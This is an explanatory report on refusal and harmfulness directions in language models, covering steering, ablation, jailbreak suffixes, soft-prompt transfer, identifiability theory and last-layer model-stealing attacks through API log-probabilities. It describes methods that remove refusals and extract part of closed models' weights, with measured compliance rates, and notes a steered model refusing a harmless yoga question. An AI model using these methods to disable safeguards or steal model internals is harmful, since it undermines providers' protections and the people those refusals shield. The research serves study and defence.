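# Recovering refusal and harmfulness directions from language models without access to their weights

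## Safety-relevant directions and the levels of access to a model

A refusal direction is a vector in a large language model's activation space that affects whether the model declines a request. Removing the vector from the model's computation makes refusals rarer, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless questions. A harmfulness direction is a related vector that tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless of how it replies. Researchers found both directions in models whose weights, the billions of numbers set by training, anyone can download. Having the weights lets researchers read and overwrite every intermediate value in the model's computation.

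Commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude are closed. Users send text through an application programming interface (API) and get back text, sometimes with a few probabilities. An auditor might want to check whether a closed model represents a request as harmful before it answers, and a developer would prefer that outsiders cannot disable its refusals. How far each can succeed depends on what the API returns and on what counts as recovering a direction.

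### From text to activations and back

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, which becomes the starting value of that token's residual stream. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has two modules: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each token position separately. Each module adds its output to the stream, so the residual stream is a running sum. Its value at a given token and layer is that token's activation at that layer.

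After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by its output matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The serving software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the chat reply is complete.

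Chat software also wraps each request in a template, a few marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The model computes activations at these tokens as it does at any other. By the last marker, it has processed the whole request but has not started the reply, so these positions are a natural place to look for signs of a coming refusal.

### Directions, probes and steering

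An activation is a point in a space with one or several thousand dimensions. Much interpretability research works on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that the distance of a point along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The usual estimate of a direction is the mean difference. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the same layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

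r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its length gives a vector u of length one. The projection of an activation x onto the direction is then the dot product x · u, a single number.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Two harmful prompts have activations (5, 3) and (7, 5), with mean (6, 4), and two harmless prompts have activations (2, 1) and (4, −1), with mean (3, 0). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean projects onto u at 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 and the harmless mean at 1.8, so a natural cut-off is the midpoint, 4.3. A new request with activation (2, 6) projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.0, which is on the harmful side, even though its first coordinate is lower than the harmless mean's.

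A simple classifier of this kind is called a probe. Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. For example, adding (3, 4) to the average harmless activation gives the average harmful one. Ablation, the opposite intervention, subtracts the activation's component along the direction: (2, 6) − 6.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), which projects to zero. The probe can then no longer distinguish harmful from harmless activations, but the component perpendicular to the direction is unchanged.

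This arithmetic does not guarantee that the vector represents harmfulness. If the harmful prompts in the sample are also longer or mention computers more often, the mean difference includes those differences too. Researchers usually check the vector by steering the model with it, since a vector that only tracked prompt length should not make the model refuse.

### One direction in thirteen models

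Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the subject its present form in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template position after the instruction. From these candidates they selected the one vector that best lowered refusals when ablated and raised them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

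The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates, and a separate classifier judged many of the replies unsafe. Adding the vector raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one steered model refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing the weights, and tested the edited models on a second benchmark, HarmBench. The edited Qwen 7B produced harmful answers in 79.2% of cases. The edited Llama-2 7B did so in 79.9% of cases without its default system prompt, but in only 22.6% with that prompt, which includes safety guidelines. So in at least one model family, a text prompt could restore much of the refusal after the direction was removed, an early hint that a single vector might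 not account for all refusal behavior.

The last experiment by Arditi and colleagues is the most relevant to closed models. They found that adversarial suffixes, which are strings an attacker appends to a request to make a model comply, suppress the spread of the refusal direction across token positions. Text alone can therefore change the same internal quantity that the researchers had changed directly.

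### Later findings on the shape of refusal

Later work has cast doubt on that title's claim that a single direction mediates refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent instead of averaging to search for vectors that change refusals without changing answers to harmless prompts. They found cones of such vectors, with up to five dimensions, in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. A cone consists of all the non-negative combinations of a few mutually perpendicular basis vectors, and every direction inside it affects refusal. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and this decline began at lower dimensions in small models.

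Perpendicular vectors in a deep network are not necessarily independent. Later layers are nonlinear functions of earlier ones, so ablating one vector early on can change how much of the other appears there. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this between the mean difference and a refusal vector perpendicular to it. They then added a stricter requirement, that ablating either vector leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer, and still found several vectors that lower refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together reduced refusals more than ablating the mean difference did. This is fairly strong evidence that refusal involves several mechanisms, at least in a small model.

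A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, because the model lacks a capability, or because the request leaves out necessary information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 directions increased both refusals of harmful prompts and mistaken refusals of benign ones, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for missing context.

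Ablation had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in categories such as incomplete questions. An imprecise vector could therefore be enough for an outsider who only wants to raise a model's refusal rate, but finding out why a model refused would require a more precise one.

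#### Harmfulness as a separate direction

The most important revision for reading a closed model comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction comes from activations at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction from activations at the template markers after it. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of the request.

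The test for this was to ask the steered model whether the request could cause harm. Harmfulness steering changed the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while refusal steering mostly left it at "No". The result for harmfulness steering is more convincing, because the "No" under refusal steering might reflect either an unchanged judgement or a greater tendency to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, lower the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions likewise had little effect on its harmfulness representation. A detector they built on this representation matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to flag unsafe content.

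In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal and harmfulness directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The two point in similar directions around layer 12 and are nearly perpendicular by layer 27, and the same general structure appeared in five model families. They therefore differ most near the output, the only part of the network that an API exposes. Chua and colleagues also compared three kinds of successful jailbreak. Persona framing suppressed refusal but left harmfulness active, while disguising a request as code suppressed both. Rewriting the request in milder terms suppressed harmfulness but left refusal active, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction determines whether a model refuses. In the persona and rewriting cases, both signals returned strongly in the activations while the model was already writing the harmful reply.

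#### One direction, many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed a refusal direction from the English prompts alone, ablated it, and tested each language with 572 harmful prompts. Compliance rose substantially across the languages in every model. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also generally raised compliance to around 90% or higher. Yoruba was an exception in that three models already complied with 57% to 83% of the harmful Yoruba prompts before any intervention.

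That left open whether Yoruba was a special case. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 25% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%, in line with the earlier result. Ablating the Belarusian direction raised English compliance to 93%. Ablating the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%, about where it started, and ablating the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%.

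A mean difference can probably pick up refusal only where the model refuses. If a model answers both harmful and harmless prompts in Bashkir, the difference between their average activations will mostly reflect topic and wording. Ivanova's measurements fit this account, since harmful and harmless prompts formed much less distinct clusters in Bashkir and Tajik than in English. All this transfer is between languages within one model, so it isn't evidence that a direction from one model will work in another.

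### Levels of access

Every experiment so far needed the weights, or at least the activations, but an outsider may have much less access. The table lists the levels from least to most.

| Access | What the outsider gets | Use for studying refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The reply | Counting refusals |
| Log-probability of the sampled token | One number for each token drawn | Seeing how likely the chosen word was |
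| Top-K log-probabilities | The same number for the K likeliest tokens, drawn or not | Comparing refusing and complying openings |
| Logit bias | The power to add a chosen number to chosen logits | Shifting the wording; bringing unlikely tokens into view |
| Embeddings | A vector for a whole text, often from a separate model | Studying the geometry of a related space |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the user's examples, with the weights still hidden | Changing behaviour |
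| Activations | Internal vectors at some or all layers | Computing mean differences and probes |
| Weights | Everything | Reading and steering at will |

The levels are only roughly ordered, because log-probabilities give a user more information about the model's output, logit bias and fine-tuning let the user change its behavior, and a provider can offer either kind of access without the other. Combinations also matter. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that earlier attacks needed both log-probabilities and logit bias to reconstruct part of a closed model's output matrix.

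### What closed models expose in late 2026

Ellis and colleagues report that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the sampled token and no longer accept logit bias, perhaps in response to those attacks. This is roughly right, but access can be more limited for the leading reasoning models and is broader for some older models.

OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6*, is the clearest evidence of strict limits on access. It requires developers to remove the log-probability parameters from a request unless they set reasoning effort, which governs how much the model deliberates before answering, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support that setting, so neither returns log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, so they may return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning. However, an outsider would then be measuring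 the model in a mode that may refuse differently from the one most customers use. The guide does not mention logit bias, embeddings or fine-tuning.

The restriction on log-probabilities predates GPT-6. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" from the GPT-5 series.

The best evidence for other providers comes from *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Meta compared open and closed models. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither gave users log-probabilities, but they could include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which returned top-K values. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small, older model, so this result does not show what Google's newer models return. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference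 page still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without a shutdown date, alongside dozens of models marked as deprecated.

On this evidence, the closed models that give outsiders the most numerical data are old ones. A study that relies on top-K log-probabilities can be careful and correct but still concern a model that its provider replaced some time ago. An outsider studying refusal in GPT-6 Astra through ordinary requests has the text of the replies to work with.

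### Three meanings of "recover"

A researcher with the weights can easily write down a direction as a vector, measure any prompt's activations along it, and steer the model with it. Work on open models therefore rarely needs to distinguish these three tasks. Without the weights, a researcher may be able to do one but not the others, so a claim to have "recovered" a refusal direction from a closed model could refer to any of them.

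Recovering a direction can mean obtaining its coordinates, the numbers that make up the vector in the target model's own activation space at a given layer, like (0.6, 0.8) in the example above. To use the coordinates, an outsider must also be able to read activations at that layer for probing or alter them for steering.

Another is to obtain a reading, a score that rises and falls with the projection onto the direction, while the vector itself stays unknown. Log-probabilities offer a neat case. Write z for the final activation, after the model has rescaled it for output, and w(a) for the vector of token a in the output matrix. The log-probability of a is z · w(a) − C, where C is a constant that all tokens share. In the difference between two tokens the constant cancels:

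log P(a) − log P(b) = z · (w(a) − w(b))

As Chlenski and colleagues stress, the right-hand side is a dot product, so someone who knows neither z nor w can use two log-probabilities from an API to measure z exactly along w(a) − w(b), up to the length of that vector. But this direction separates two words at the output, while the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues comes from inside the network, and experiments are needed to show whether a measurement along one tracks the other. There is some reason for optimism, because Wang and colleagues chose among their candidate vectors with a refusal score that compares the total probability of typical refusing first words with that of all other first words. The score needs only the output distribution, though more of it than most APIs return. However, it measures refusal, and the work on harmfulness gives good reason not to treat it as a measure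 of harmfulness too.

The remaining meaning is control, the ability to push the model along the direction. The obvious way is to add a vector to the activations, which needs the deepest access. Fine-tuning can do something similar from outside the model. In the models Zhao and colleagues studied, fine-tuning led the models to accept harmful instructions while their representation of harmfulness barely changed. Text can also provide control. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress one of their independent refusal directions, and the model complied 36% of the time when given them. They needed the weights to find the suffixes, but the suffixes themselves are text and can be entered through any interface.

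## Why a model's outputs do not fix its internal directions

An outsider could not determine the coordinates of a closed model's refusal direction even by sending it every possible prompt and recording the exact probability of every next token. Two networks can compute the same function with their activations in different coordinate systems, so the outsider could not tell from the outputs which network produced them.

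### Two networks, one function

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) worked through this argument in a very small model. They wanted to explain why two earlier studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. The failure was puzzling because doctored images that fool one image classifier often fool another, and text jailbreaks often transfer between language models.

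The network in their model turns an input x into a list of H activations, φ(x), and takes the dot product with a fixed readout vector w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Now take any invertible H-by-H matrix Q and build a twin network with activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and readout vector Qᵀw. The two matrices cancel in the twin's output:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both networks. In a language model, the equivalent is a change to the text of the prompt.

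However, adding the same steering vector δ to both networks' activations can change their outputs differently. The first network's output changes by w · δ, while the twin's changes by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). These changes match for a particular δ only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. They match for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, meaning both networks have the same readout vector, and an arbitrary Q need not satisfy this condition.

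In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the readout vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2, 6), which gives an output of 6.0. A quarter turn, which sends each point (a, b) to (b, −a), produces a twin network with activation (6, −2) and readout vector (0.8, −0.6). Its output is 4.8 + 1.2, also 6.0. Adding (3, 4) to the first network's activation raises its output by 5, but adding it to the twin's activation changes the output by 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. Raising the twin's output by 5 takes the turned vector, (4, −3). Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell which network produced them, so they can't tell which vector to use.

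The same construction works at a hidden layer. In an appendix to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix A and multiply the next layer's weights by A⁻¹ to compensate. A steering vector v then becomes Av. In a transformer, every module that reads from or writes to the residual stream needs a matching adjustment. Transformers also rescale activations by their length before each module reads them, which rules out many matrices that stretch the space but still allows rotations, because rotations preserve length.

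### How much survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues then calculated how much of a steering vector's effect remains if Q is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. They took the most effective vector of a given length, which is parallel to w, and defined the transfer ratio R as its effect on the twin divided by its effect on the original. R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw points in a uniformly random direction, R has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions.

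On average R is zero, and it is negative as often as it is positive, so the copied vector is equally likely to push the twin's output the right way or the wrong way. The average absolute value of R is about √(2/(πH)), and the chance of a large value has an upper bound:

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With H = 4096, the width of several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the first formula gives √(2/(π × 4096)) ≈ 0.012, so the vector keeps a little over 1% of its effect. The probability that R reaches 0.1 in either direction is at most 2 exp(−4095 × 0.01/2) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. Under these assumptions, copying a vector from a surrogate is no better than picking one at random.

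By the paper's own formulas, the typical size of the transferred effect falls only in proportion to 1/√H. The chance of a large effect falls exponentially with H, but the paper overstates the result by saying that the size does too. In the linear model, an attacker could therefore compensate by making the vector 80 times longer and trying both signs. In a real network, a vector that long would probably overwhelm the activation and produce nonsense.

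### Experiments on trained networks

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, with the same architecture and training data. All reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign them to a chosen wrong class. Perturbations of the pixels worked on new classifiers about as often as on the classifiers used in the search, or slightly less often. Perturbations of the activations at an inner layer worked on the classifiers used in the search but rarely on the others.

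Optimising against as many as seven classifiers at once did not improve transfer. This fits the theory, because if each network has its own orientation, a vector that works on seven of them gives no information about the eighth. Larger perturbations didn't help either. Perturbations at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had diverged less there.

For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors that enter the model where the vectors for ordinary tokens would go but do not correspond to any words. The vectors' length must match the model's width, so the researchers sorted eight models into three groups with widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120. They attacked each model five times and tried each soft prompt on the other models in its group. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with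 high scores for replies that were both harmful and helpful to the requester. Soft prompts that raised the attacked model's score mostly left the other models' scores unchanged.

This result is weaker than the one for image classifiers. The search for soft prompts was unstable, and some runs barely worked even on the attacked model, so the failure of those runs on other models means little. Gupta and colleagues list this instability as a limitation.

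#### When the activations line up

The researchers then looked for cases where soft prompts do transfer. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these, and many worked as well on the new model as on the one originally attacked.

Two similarity measures suggest why. The average cosine between two models' activations for the same text, compared coordinate by coordinate, was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for pairs of independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar different texts' activations are to one another within each model, and rotating either model's activations does not change it. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned pairs and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent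 pairs.

A pair with a cosine near zero and a CKA near 1 fits the rotation argument, since the activations have similar shapes but different orientations. However, the formula printed in the paper leaves out the centring step, and without it a large component common to all texts could inflate the CKA score. The fine-tuned models also share nearly all their weights, so the experiment can't show that their shared orientation alone made the difference. A cleaner test would be to rotate one model's internal coordinates without changing its outputs and check whether the soft prompts stop working.

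Gupta and colleagues found a second case of transfer in vision-language models that use a projector, a module that converts image features into vectors for the language model. No two models had similar image activations just after the projector. When the researchers bypassed the projector and optimised those vectors against the language model alone, the attacks did transfer. Text attacks on the same family of models succeeded on new models at rates from 0 to 100%. The theory guarantees perfect transfer for text only if two models compute exactly the same function, which these evidently did not.

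### What the outputs do determine

The twin network shows that a model's outputs determine its internal representations at best up to a linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that this map is the only ambiguity at the final layer for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The proof starts from the formula in the previous section, which equates the difference between two log-probabilities with z · (w(a) − w(b)), where z is the final activation and w(a) is the output matrix's vector for token a. Suppose a second model, with z′ and w′ in place of z and w, gives the same probabilities on every prompt. Then, for every pair of tokens,

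z · (w(a) − w(b)) = z′ · (w′(a) − w′(b))

If the final activations have M dimensions, choose M pairs of tokens. Put the first model's difference vectors into the columns of a matrix L and the second model's into L′. The M equations become Lᵀz = L′ᵀz′. If both matrices are invertible,

z = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ z′

The matrix in front of z′ depends only on the token vectors, so it is the same for every prompt. A single invertible linear map therefore turns all the second model's final activations into the first model's.

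The theorem requires M linearly independent difference vectors, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Meeting this condition takes at least M + 1 tokens, which is rarely a problem for language models. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, many times the dimension of its activations.

Call the map A, so that z = Az′. If the projection v · z measures harmfulness in the first model, then (Aᵀv) · z′ gives the same number in the second. The outputs therefore determine whether a linear probe can measure harmfulness from the final activation, but not the probe's coordinates. They also do not determine the angles between directions. An invertible map can stretch the space, so two directions that are perpendicular in one model's final layer may be far from perpendicular in another model with identical outputs.

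#### Models of different widths

Roeder and colleagues assumed that both models have the same width. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) removed both that assumption and the diversity condition. Some parts of the final activation may have no effect on any token's probability, and two models with the same outputs can differ in those parts in any way, including nonlinearly. The parts that do affect the probabilities occupy a subspace of the same dimension in both models, and a linear map still connects one model's parts to the other's.

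Marconato and colleagues used this to show that certain linear properties hold either in every model with a given output distribution or in none. One example concerns the question "Is the text written in English?" Suppose a linear probe on a text's final activation can predict how a model would divide its probability between "yes" and "no" if that question followed the text. If the probe uses only the parts of the activation that affect the outputs, every model with the same output distribution has such a probe too. A question about whether a request could cause harm has the same form, and is close to the one Zhao and colleagues put to their steered models. An outsider with a model that perfectly reproduced a closed model's output distribution could therefore check whether the closed model has a linear harmfulness probe of this kind at its final layer.

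The copy would have to use the same tokens as the target, since the proof compares probabilities token by token. Marconato and colleagues expect a version of the result to hold for the tokens that two vocabularies share, but they haven't proved it.

### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Nobody outside the provider has a perfect copy of a closed model. At best, an outsider could train a surrogate whose outputs are close to the original's. Whether its activations would also be close depends on how we define "close".

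The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much two models' output distributions differ. It averages the gap between the models' log-probabilities, weighting each token by the probability the first model gives it. Training a surrogate on text sampled from the target amounts to reducing the KL divergence between them. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map comes close to matching their final activations.

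The researchers rearrange the tokens' vectors and move each activation along with the vector of its most likely token. Each prompt keeps the same most likely token, but the next most likely tokens change. The researchers then lengthen the token vectors, which concentrates nearly all the probability on the most likely token, so the others barely affect the KL divergence. In a simulation, making the vectors six times longer cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of activations, stayed at or below 0.001 throughout.

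This could easily affect refusal. When a user asks for a bread recipe, the first word of a refusal is extremely unlikely. Two models could differ greatly in how unlikely they make it, and so in how close they are to refusing, with almost no effect on the KL divergence.

The evidence that trained networks behave this way is less clear. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, using two-dimensional activations so they could plot them. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in the other. The two networks had almost the same test loss, but the KL divergence between them was fairly large, about 1.1. The example therefore shows that networks with nearly equal performance can differ internally, but not that networks with nearly equal outputs can. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar activations,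 which gives some hope that large language models do too.

#### Comparing logits instead

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, found that the logit distance does give a guarantee. This is the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits, after shifting each model's logits to average zero. It gives every token equal weight, however improbable. The smaller the distance, the closer the models' final activations are to a linear match. If a concept can be read linearly from one model, a smaller distance also means it can be read better from the other.

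A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if neither model ever gives any token a very low probability. If every probability is at least τ, then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Even at that value, the multiplier is about 23 million. Real language models give most tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the bound useless in practice. The 2026 paper shows that a better proof could not improve it much.

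The team also tested the difference by distillation. They trained teacher networks to recognise 33 classes of bird in synthetic images and to encode attributes such as crest colour in a linearly readable form. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence named the birds at least as accurately as the teachers, but linear probes on their activations identified the attribute only slightly more often than chance (about 3%). Probes on students trained to match the teachers' logits did far better, and in one version of the method their accuracy was within 17 percentage points of that of probes on the teachers.

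These networks had only ten-dimensional final activations, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language models. Still, the theory and the experiment both suggest that a surrogate could imitate a closed model's replies well yet lack its internal directions. An interface that returns only the top few log-probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out the improbable tokens, which have little weight in the KL divergence.

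### How far the argument reaches

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. The rotation assumption is still right in one respect for independently trained models, where cosines below 0.05 mean that a vector's raw coordinates in one model give almost no information about another. But it is much too pessimistic about transferring directions between related models. If a company builds a closed product by fine-tuning a public model, directions computed from the public weights may work in the product with little or no adjustment.

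Recovering refusal and harmfulness directions is also harder than the identifiability theorems imply, because the theorems cover only the final activation and researchers usually look for these directions in earlier layers. Nielsen and colleagues call extending the theorems to intermediate layers an open problem. Two models with identical outputs could in principle reach a refusal through different intermediate steps, and then no linear map would connect their middle layers.

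Even a researcher who can read and change the activations faces a further ambiguity. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that if a change to a layer has no effect on the logits, adding it to a steering vector produces a different vector with the same effect. The researcher can't tell from behaviour alone which of the two is the real direction. The proof relies on a linear approximation, and the experiments support a weaker claim. On two open models, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made little difference to how automatic classifiers rated traits such as formality and truthfulness, but it changed the logits a lot. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B, the steering vector moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118. A vector with no effect on the outputs would not have moved them at all. The work on cones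 by Wollschläger and colleagues is still the better evidence that refusal has no unique direction.

The strongest objection to the symmetry argument is that researchers might be able to estimate the unknown map. A 4096-by-4096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries, but a researcher who can read both models' activations gets 4,096 equations from each prompt. If the relationship is exactly linear, 4,096 suitably varied prompts are enough to solve for every entry. Roeder and colleagues fitted a map of this kind, in two dimensions, between two separately trained word-prediction models, and the activations lined up closely. Ordinary users of a closed model can't use this method because they can't read its activations.

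The symmetry also does not prevent an outsider from measuring a projection, since both networks in the quarter-turn example give the same output of 6.0. At the final layer, the proof by Roeder and colleagues gives a formula for the map between two models, and this formula requires nothing from the target except the differences between the token vectors in its output matrix.

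## Reconstructing the output layer from log-probabilities

The token vectors in that formula are the rows of the output matrix W. In 2024, two research groups independently showed that an ordinary API customer could recover this matrix from commercial models, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Providers have since closed off most of the access the attacks relied on. Khilar (2026) points out in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that nobody has extended the attacks past this layer.

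### Why logits reveal a model's width

If the final activation z has d numbers and the vocabulary has V tokens, the output matrix W has V rows and d columns, and Wz is the list of V logits. V is usually much larger than d; the original LLaMA models, for instance, had 32,000 tokens and widths (d) between 4,096 and 8,192. Since Wz is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, the logits for every prompt lie in the same d-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space, a limit called the softmax bottleneck.

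A toy model has four tokens, two-dimensional activations, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt with final activation (3, 1) gets the logits (3, 1, 4, 5), and a prompt with activation (1, 2) gets (1, 2, 3, 0). A third prompt, with activation (2, −1), gets (2, −1, 1, 5), which is the list for (3, 1) minus the list for (1, 2). The logits for any other prompt are also some combination of those two lists. Someone who sees only the logits can conclude that the activations have two dimensions.

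For a real model, researchers put the logits for each prompt into a column of a matrix Q and compute its singular value decomposition. This breaks Q into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In exact arithmetic, at most d singular values are nonzero. Rounding makes the others tiny instead of zero, so researchers look for the largest drop between consecutive values.

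An API that returns log-probabilities instead of logits leaks the same information, because subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary removes the constant that all tokens share.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested the method on six open models. The estimated width was correct or off by one for five of them, including LLaMA 65B, whose width is 8,192. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because that model's final activations vary in only 757 dimensions at ordinary numerical precision. The method therefore measures the number of dimensions a model uses, which may be fewer than the number it has.

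### Recovering W up to an unknown matrix

The same decomposition gives the outsider the output matrix W up to an unknown invertible d-by-d matrix G. Q equals WH, where the columns of H are the final activations for the prompts. The decomposition finds a V-by-d matrix whose columns span the same subspace as those of W, and any such matrix has the form WG.

No number of further queries can reveal G, because

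Wz = (WG)(G⁻¹z)

In the toy model, let G have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). WG then has the rows (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the activation z = (3, 1) becomes G⁻¹z = (2, 1). Multiplying WG by G⁻¹z gives the same logits as before, 3, 1, 4 and 5, so a model with these weights and activations would be indistinguishable from the original. This is the symmetry of the previous section applied to the last layer. Putting the rows of WG into the formula of Roeder and colleagues therefore gives G⁻¹z rather than z.

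Carlini and colleagues measured the quality of their reconstructions by using the true weights to find the best-fitting G and computing the remaining error. The root-mean-square error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 for the six open models, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

#### Narrowing G to a rotation

Knowing the architecture helps determine G. Nearly all language models normalise the final activation, which puts it on a sphere, and W then stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid to the observed logits reveals how W stretches the space and leaves only a rotation (possibly with a reflection) undetermined. Carlini and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is unavoidable for transformers. They demonstrated the fit on Pythia-14M, a very small open model.

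Fitting the ellipsoid would be useful for studying refusal because it determines W up to a rotation. Rotations preserve angles, so an outsider could measure the cosine between two final-layer directions. Here W includes the learned scaling of the normalisation layer.

The obstacles are the price of collecting the logits and the amount of computation. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated that the fit needs about d²/2 complete sets of logits. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, these would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, the company's smallest generative model, and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo, they would cost over $16 million. The computation also grows with the sixth power of d. Extrapolating from fits in at most 256 dimensions, the researchers estimated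 that it would take thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn against taking that figure literally.

Carlini and colleagues suggest another way to determine G. Providers often store weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and in principle only one choice of G would turn the recovered matrix into a properly rounded one. Finding that G is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case, but particular cases could be easier.

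### The attacks on OpenAI's models

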